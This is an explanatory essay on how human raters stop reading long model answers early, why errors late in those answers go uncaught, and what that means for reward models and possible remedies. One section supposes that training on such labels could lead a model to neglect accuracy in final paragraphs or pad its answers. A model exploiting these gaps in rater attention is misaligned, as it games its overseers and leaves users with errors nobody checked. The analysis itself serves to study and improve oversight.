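A simple calculation shows how quickly a decision can come. Suppose a rater picks up one piece of evidence from each sentence, and each piece points to the better answer with probability $q$. If $n$ more pieces have pointed to A than to B, the odds that A is better are

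$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^n$$

Suppose she stops once she is at least 90% sure. If one answer is clearly better and $q$ is 0.8, she needs a lead of two pieces, which takes about 3 sentences on average. In a closer comparison, with $q$ at 0.65, she needs a lead of four, which takes about 11 sentences. She stops long before the end of two 800-word answers, even though the later sentences are as informative as the earlier ones.

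Foraging and early decisions would both explain much of what is in the recordings. Foragers leave poor patches sooner, so a foraging rater would read less of an answer she will reject. A rater who has already decided against an answer also has no reason to finish it. In both cases, skipping would increase towards the end of an answer because more raters would have left or decided by then.

The two explanations differ more clearly on hard choices. If raters stop when they have decided, they should read further when the two answers are close. Raters who disagreed had probably faced closer comparisons on average, but their coverage was no higher than that of raters who agreed. They spent longer on each word and moved between the answers slightly more, perhaps because they were thinking harder. This counts somewhat against a pure decision rule. But the test is weak, because two raters can disagree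 even when each finds the choice easy, for example if one prefers brevity and the other detail.

Comparing how much raters skip of the first and second answers they open would be a stronger test. Raters can seldom decide before they have seen part of both answers, so if they stop reading once they have decided, they should skip more of the second. If they instead leave each answer when its own yield drops, they should skip about as much of both, provided the answers are equally good. De Langis and colleagues recorded the order in which raters visited the answers, and researchers could use their public data to make this comparison.

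The returns to the chosen answer fit the decision account better, at least if raters were checking text they had already read, because a forager looking for new information would have little reason to go back to it. Foraging more easily explains why length and layout influenced attention in IFLLM, since the effort of reaching further text matters in that account. The two accounts can also be combined, as in the decision version of Charnov's rule, where a passage has value to a rater only if it might correct her choice. On present evidence, raters probably skip more of rejected answers mainly because they have already decided. Diminishing returns may explain more of how they read within an answer, but the recordings don't establish that.

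Research on other kinds of judgement supports the idea that people decide early. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies of how people judge things such as their peers, marriage prospects and political candidates. People expected themselves and others to look at more evidence before deciding than they actually did. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat the result, and it succeeded. That attempt was part of a project by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) in which 14 of 26 replications succeeded.

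For developers, the gap between how much raters expect to read and how much they do read matters as much as the early decision. Raters may sincerely believe that they will read both answers carefully, and a developer who writes the instructions may overestimate their reading in the same way. This extrapolates from Klein and O'Brien's finding, because their participants were not comparing model answers. Their results also don't imply that people use too little information, because someone who decides sooner than she expected may still have seen enough.

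How early people stop depends on the task. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* is a paper on how people judge whether two things go together. Citing earlier research on first impressions, it reports that people may stop looking when what they have seen gives a clear picture of a person. *Active information sampling in health and disease*, a review, describes experiments in which people who watched a light to work out how often it came on gathered more evidence than was worth gathering, while people who drew cards to find the most profitable deck gathered too little.

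Curiosity can also keep people looking. In *Metacognition of curiosity*, participants turned over more cards than they had predicted, even though the information on them had no practical use. A second group that made no predictions turned over even more. A rater who finds a topic interesting may likewise keep reading after she has decided. This may be one reason why the IFLLM workers, who chose their own topics, returned to text they had already seen.

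A rater's confidence is a poor sign that she has read enough. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, people who received only half of the relevant information were more confident in their recommendation (0.71 on average) than people who received all of it (0.65). When some of those who had received half then saw the rest, their confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The researchers withheld the information, whereas a rater chooses where to stop, but she also doesn't know what the remaining text contains. A developer that gives more weight to confident ratings may therefore favour some of the raters who stopped early.

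## Whether errors late in a long answer go unnoticed

Recordings of raters show where people looked but not which errors they missed. A rater who never looks at the last paragraph will miss an error there, but one who reads it may miss the error too. To find out how much position matters, researchers would have to plant the same error at different places in long answers and count how many people catch it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with human readers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) varies the position of errors in long answers, but it tests reward models. The closest evidence on people comes from studies of errors planted in short answers, programmers reviewing code and people searching images.

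### Errors planted in short answers

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people a model's answers to everyday questions, such as which apartment to rent. Each answer was about 200 words, with one paragraph for each of three parts of the decision. Two of the three answers each participant saw broke a stated requirement. One answer proposed installing a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the error by comparing the two.

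Participants correctly described the error in 38% of the faulty answers, or 30% when the assistant had first asked about their preferences. This difference could be due to chance. Some participants may have noticed an error without mentioning it. After the researchers explained the errors, participants said they had noticed 50% of them, or 40% if the assistant had asked questions, though hindsight may have inflated these figures.

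Early stopping cannot easily explain so many misses. At 250 words per minute, a 200-word answer takes 48 seconds to read. Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on each answer before starting the evaluation, or 55 seconds if the assistant had asked questions. People therefore miss many errors in text they had time to read, and early stopping would add to these misses in a long answer. The error could fall in any of the three paragraphs, but Zheng and colleagues designed the experiment to compare topics the assistant had asked about with topics it hadn't, so it provides little evidence about whether people miss more errors in later paragraphs.

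Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the answer's source.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, put every error at the end. Their 24 participants judged whether a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had left the reasoning intact and attached the wrong conclusion. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the estimated share of errors that people caught was:

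| Length of answer | Share of errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Middle third | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Longest third | 31% | 17% to 49% |

Random guessing between "correct" and "incorrect" would have caught half of the faulty answers. Participants apparently tended to trust the answers, even when the last line contradicted the reasoning above it. The differences between lengths are much less certain, because there were only seven faulty answers across three lengths. Each estimate is therefore based on only a few problems, and some problems may have been harder than others.

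### The last file in a code review

Programmers who review each other's code also search a long text for an unknown number of errors. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer submits a set of changes called a pull request, and reviewers read the changed files and comment on them. The site lists the files in alphabetical order.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects. In the 26,685 that had comments from people, files near the top of the list received more comments than files near the bottom. The correlation between position and number of comments was modest (−0.20), but it remained after the researchers controlled for how much of each file had changed, how many people had commented and whether the file was a test. However, the alphabetical order of the list may still put different kinds of file at the end, and a reviewer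 who comments on a file has paid attention to it but may not have found a defect.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Everyone reviewed the same five short files without knowing that two contained a planted defect. One of the defective files came first and the other last, and the researchers swapped them for about half the participants.

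One defect was an unhandled case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break", a command that stops a program from running on into the next set of instructions. Participants found them at these rates:

| Defect | When its file came first | When its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
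| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the unhandled case were 64% lower. Odds are the number of people who found the error divided by the number who missed it, so this figure sounds larger than the fall in detection from 61% to 36%. The drop for the missing "break" could be due to chance.

They suggest that position matters more for defects that take effort to find. To find the unhandled case, a reviewer had to compare the documentation with the code, whereas an experienced programmer can recognise a missing "break" at a glance. If the same holds for model answers, raters would miss a late contradiction more often than a late absurdity. But the experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, because the difference between the two drops is small enough to be due to chance.

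Participants had the last file on screen for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. So detection fell even though most people presumably looked at the last file. The drop might have been larger if the researchers had not excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. When asked afterwards, 73% of participants said that position had not affected whether they found the unhandled case. Raters may be just as unaware of such an effect, so asking them might not reveal it.

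Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for lasting consequences in 330,343 pull requests by counting how often a reviewed file later needed changes as part of a bug fix. The share was 56.7% for the first file and 61.5% for the thirtieth. This difference is small and may not be caused by careless reviewing of later files, because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and these had higher bug rates anyway.

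### Stopping after the first find

A rater checking an answer doesn't know how many errors it contains, just as people searching an image for hidden targets don't know how many there are. In *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search* (2012), Cain, Vul and colleagues had separate groups search displays with varying numbers of targets. Targets were equally common overall for every group, but their distribution across the displays differed. People searched longer when they expected more targets, and they revised their expectations as they searched. Compared with an ideal searcher, they acted as if the distribution were more uniform than it was.

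As in the fishing game, what a find implies about the rest depends on how the items are spread. Suppose that answers contain one error on average and that a rater has read closely enough to catch 60% of whatever errors there are. The number she should expect to have missed is then:

| Errors found so far | Errors concentrated in some answers | Errors scattered at random | Exactly one error in every answer |
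|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.40 | Impossible |

The first column of estimates assumes a geometric distribution, the type used in the experiment, in which a share $q^n$ of answers has at least $n$ errors. If the rater has found $k$ errors and would have missed a share $m$ of them, she should expect

$$(k+1)\,\frac{qm}{1-qm}$$

more. Here $q$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 0.4. If some answers are unreliable throughout and others are sound, finding one error is therefore a reason to look harder for the next.

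People can use a simpler rule when targets are easy to find. In *When is it time to move to the next raspberry bush?* (2013), Wolfe studied visual search as a kind of berry picking. He reports in a later talk, *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time*, that Charnov's theorem describes what people do in basic tasks of this sort. Errors in an answer are usually much rarer than berries on a bush, so a rater can't rely on how quickly she is finding them and has to estimate how many remain.

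People who have found one target often miss a second. Radiologists have studied this problem for over 50 years under the name "satisfaction of search" (reviewed in Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021). According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, experiments by Berbaum and colleagues disproved the idea behind the name, that a radiologist who finds one abnormality is satisfied and stops looking.

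*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported evidence that people do stop early. The researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of natural scenes. Some scenes contained a face that was easy to see, some a face that was hard to see, and some both.

Even the size of the effect is in doubt. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed that the usual calculation is biased and can show an effect where there is none. When they corrected the calculation in two of their own datasets, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In the code-review experiment, finding one defect made no detectable difference to finding the other. Twenty-six people found both, and about 25 would have done so if the two were unrelated.

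Unlike a radiologist, a rater may have good reason to stop at the first error, because that error may settle her choice. Suppose she finds a wrong date in the second paragraph of answer A and chooses B. If A also recommends a dangerous dose in its ninth paragraph, her choice is still right. But if the dangerous dose is at the end of B, she has rejected the safer answer for a trivial mistake.

A developer could tell raters to expect several errors so that they keep looking after the first, but this may not be enough. In *Great expectations*, a 2021 study of how instructions affect visual search, people with low expectations found both targets in 56% of the two-target displays, compared with 53% for people with high expectations. The difference could be due to chance.

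### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how stopping early and overlooking errors could combine. Suppose that an answer has ten paragraphs and that 5% of the raters still reading stop at the end of each one. Raters who read an error catch it 60% of the time. The share of raters who catch an error in paragraph $i$ is then

$$d_i = 0.6 \times 0.95^{\,i-1}$$

If three people rate the answer independently, the chance that at least one catches the error is

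$$1 - (1 - d_i)^3$$

The results for three positions are:

| Position of the error | One rater catches it | At least one of three catches it | At least two of three catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paragraph | 60% | 94% | 65% |
| Fifth paragraph | 49% | 87% | 48% |
| Tenth paragraph | 38% | 76% | 32% |

More raters help if the developer acts on any single report of an error. If the developer takes a majority vote, going from one rater to three raises the chance that an early error counts from 60% to 65%, but lowers the chance for a late error from 38% to 32%. Two of the three raters must notice the error, and fewer raters are still reading carefully by the tenth paragraph.

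The figures also assume that raters stop at different places. If they all stop after the sixth paragraph, perhaps because a long block of code follows, nobody catches an error in the tenth, however many raters there are. In a less extreme case, either all the raters reach the last paragraph, which happens 63% of the time, or they all stop before it. A single rater still catches a late error 38% of the time, but the chance that at least one of three catches it falls from 76% to 59%. Adding more raters can raise that chance to at most 63%, which it reaches with about ten, whereas ten independent raters would catch the error 99% of the time.

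These numbers are invented. Given the results of Zheng and colleagues, 60% may be too high a detection rate for errors that somebody reads. A lower rate would reduce detection in every paragraph but leave the ratio between the last paragraph and the first at 0.63. In the code-review experiment, the corresponding ratio for the unhandled case was 0.59. A drop of this size is therefore plausible, but it could be much smaller for errors that are easy to recognise.

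### What a reward model would learn

Suppose that raters compare two answers that are equally good apart from one error. Those who catch the error prefer the other answer, and those who miss it choose at random. If a share $d$ of raters catches it, the flawless answer wins a share $(1+d)/2$ of the comparisons. By the reward-model equation, the error therefore costs an answer

$$\ln\frac{1+d}{1-d}$$

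points. An error in the first paragraph, which 60% of raters catch, costs 1.39 points. The same error in the tenth paragraph costs 0.80. If every rater stopped before the tenth paragraph, it would cost nothing, however many labels the developer collected.

Training a language model on these scores would reward accuracy less in the last paragraphs of its answers. It could even favour leaving a late error in, if checking the claim makes the answer longer or less confident and raters who read that far dislike this. This follows from the assumptions, but nobody has shown that it happens in training.

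The reward model might also do better than its labels. It processes the whole text, so it could learn from errors in early paragraphs that raters dislike a certain kind of mistake, then penalise that mistake wherever it appears. *Long-form RewardBench* includes a test of two models with errors at different positions. A Skywork reward model of the usual scoring type was more accurate when the error came towards the end. GPT-4o, which judged the answers in words, did worst with errors in the middle.

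At least one reward model therefore does not neglect endings. The benchmark paper suggests that the pairs used to train such models often differ mainly in their later parts. Late errors could still go unnoticed, because this result comes from a single reward model and the test did not examine how far the raters behind the model's training data had read.

Early stopping would do more harm if models tended to make their mistakes late. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, report that models summarising long documents tend to do this. In the worked example, a rater catches 48% of errors if they are spread evenly over the ten paragraphs, and 40% if they all fall in the last three. The tendency may have nothing to do with raters, since staying accurate may get harder as a model's text grows.

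### How length could earn undeserved credit

Raters often favour longer answers, and a rater can see that an answer is long without reading it. If she takes length as a sign of thoroughness, she gives the answer credit for paragraphs she hasn't checked. None of the recordings of raters shows whether they prefer longer answers for their content or for their length. Length can also count against an answer, and de Langis and colleagues consider excessive verbosity a reasonable ground for deciding early.

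Partial reading doesn't favour long answers by itself, since a rater who stops early also misses whatever is good in the later paragraphs. The problem arises when she gives credit for the extra text but doesn't penalise the extra errors. Suppose that one paragraph in ten contains an error, and that raters stop and catch errors as in the worked example. The errors in answers of different lengths are then:

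| Length of answer | Errors in the answer | Errors a rater catches | Errors a rater misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 paragraphs | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 10 paragraphs | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 20 paragraphs | 2.00 | 0.77 | 1.23 |

Doubling an answer from 10 to 20 paragraphs doubles the errors, but raters catch only 60% more of them on average. However long the answer gets, the average number caught never exceeds 1.2, because so few raters read that far. If every extra paragraph also made the answer look a little more thorough, raters would eventually favor padded answers in their labels. Whether this happens at ordinary lengths depends on how much credit raters give for length, and the example includes no estimate of that.

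### Remedies and what they cost

No trial appears to have compared the following remedies with ordinary preference annotation of long answers, so the evidence for them is indirect.

A developer could have raters judge each paragraph or claim separately. Raters would then have to give some attention to the end of an answer, and each judgement would apply only to text they were supposed to have read. The reward model would also learn which paragraph contained the error.

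Reading two 800-word answers in full takes a rater 6.4 minutes at 250 words per minute. At $12 an hour, that costs $1.28 before the rater has judged anything. The results may also be poor. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short summaries of 496 descriptions, which cost nearly £800 in total, including pilots. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When experts examined a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error.

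False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. If one paragraph in ten contains an error, and raters catch 60% of those but also wrongly mark 7% of the correct paragraphs, about half of their marks will be wrong. Letting people judge individual paragraphs doesn't guarantee that they read carefully. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants could mark individual paragraphs for changes but still accepted 57% of the faulty ones, or 66% if the assistant had asked questions.

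Asking for a judgement after every paragraph could also replace one bias in the overall verdict with another. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, cite research suggesting that whether people give more weight to early or late evidence depends partly on whether they update their beliefs as they go or only at the end.

Language models could take over some of the checking. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports only moderate agreement between models and people marking passages in texts, but the models could match the level of agreement among crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models checking financial documents were best at finding errors in the final section and worst in the middle. Models might therefore be most useful where human raters have stopped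 reading, but the labels would then partly reflect the checking model's own mistakes.

Another remedy is to vary which part of an answer raters see first. In the code-review experiment, moving a file from last to first raised detection of one defect from 36% to 61%. But another part then has to come last. If half the raters in the worked example saw paragraphs 6 to 10 before paragraphs 1 to 5, detection would be 53% for the first paragraph and 43% for the tenth, instead of 60% and 38%. The labels would miss fewer errors in late paragraphs, but raters would catch no more errors overall, because average detection across all ten paragraphs would stay at 48%.

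Reordering an answer also changes what raters judge. Files in a code review can often stand alone, but a paragraph that begins "The second problem with this approach" makes little sense at the top of an answer. Raters might blame the answer for confusion the developer caused by moving the paragraph. The method suits lists and answers with independent sections better than arguments or instructions.

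De Langis and colleagues propose, but did not test, asking raters questions about the later part of an answer. This would give raters a reason to read on, especially if the questions came after the choice and varied from task to task. Shubi and Berzak's recordings show that readers who know a question in advance spend less time on text that doesn't help them answer it, so raters who can predict the question could focus on one sentence and neglect the rest.

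People may answer such questions properly even at the end of a long task. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), a preprint covering five surveys and 15,159 people, reports that moving questions later in a survey hardly affected the quality of the answers. However, survey respondents have to answer every item, whereas a rater can skip a paragraph without anyone noticing.

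Each question takes time to write and answer. If answering takes 30 seconds, it costs 10 cents at 12 dollars an hour. That averages one cent per comparison if the developer asks about one comparison in ten. Raters would also need to know that a wrong answer has consequences. Even then, a rater may correctly say what the last paragraph is about without having checked whether it is true.

Finally, developers could have raters judge shorter answers. In the worked example, 49% of raters catch an error in the last of five paragraphs, compared with 38% in the last of ten. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds of a given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten more files would reduce the odds by 60%. But files from pull requests of about ten files, rather than from the smallest ones, were least often involved in later bugs,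 perhaps because reviewers of very small changes lacked context.

In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people caught the fewest errors in the shortest third of answers, so the results do not support making answers as short as possible either. Shorter answers also leave out material that some users need. If the developer shortens answers only for rating, the reward model has to score long answers from preferences about short ones, which provide no direct evidence about the quality of a long answer's later paragraphs.
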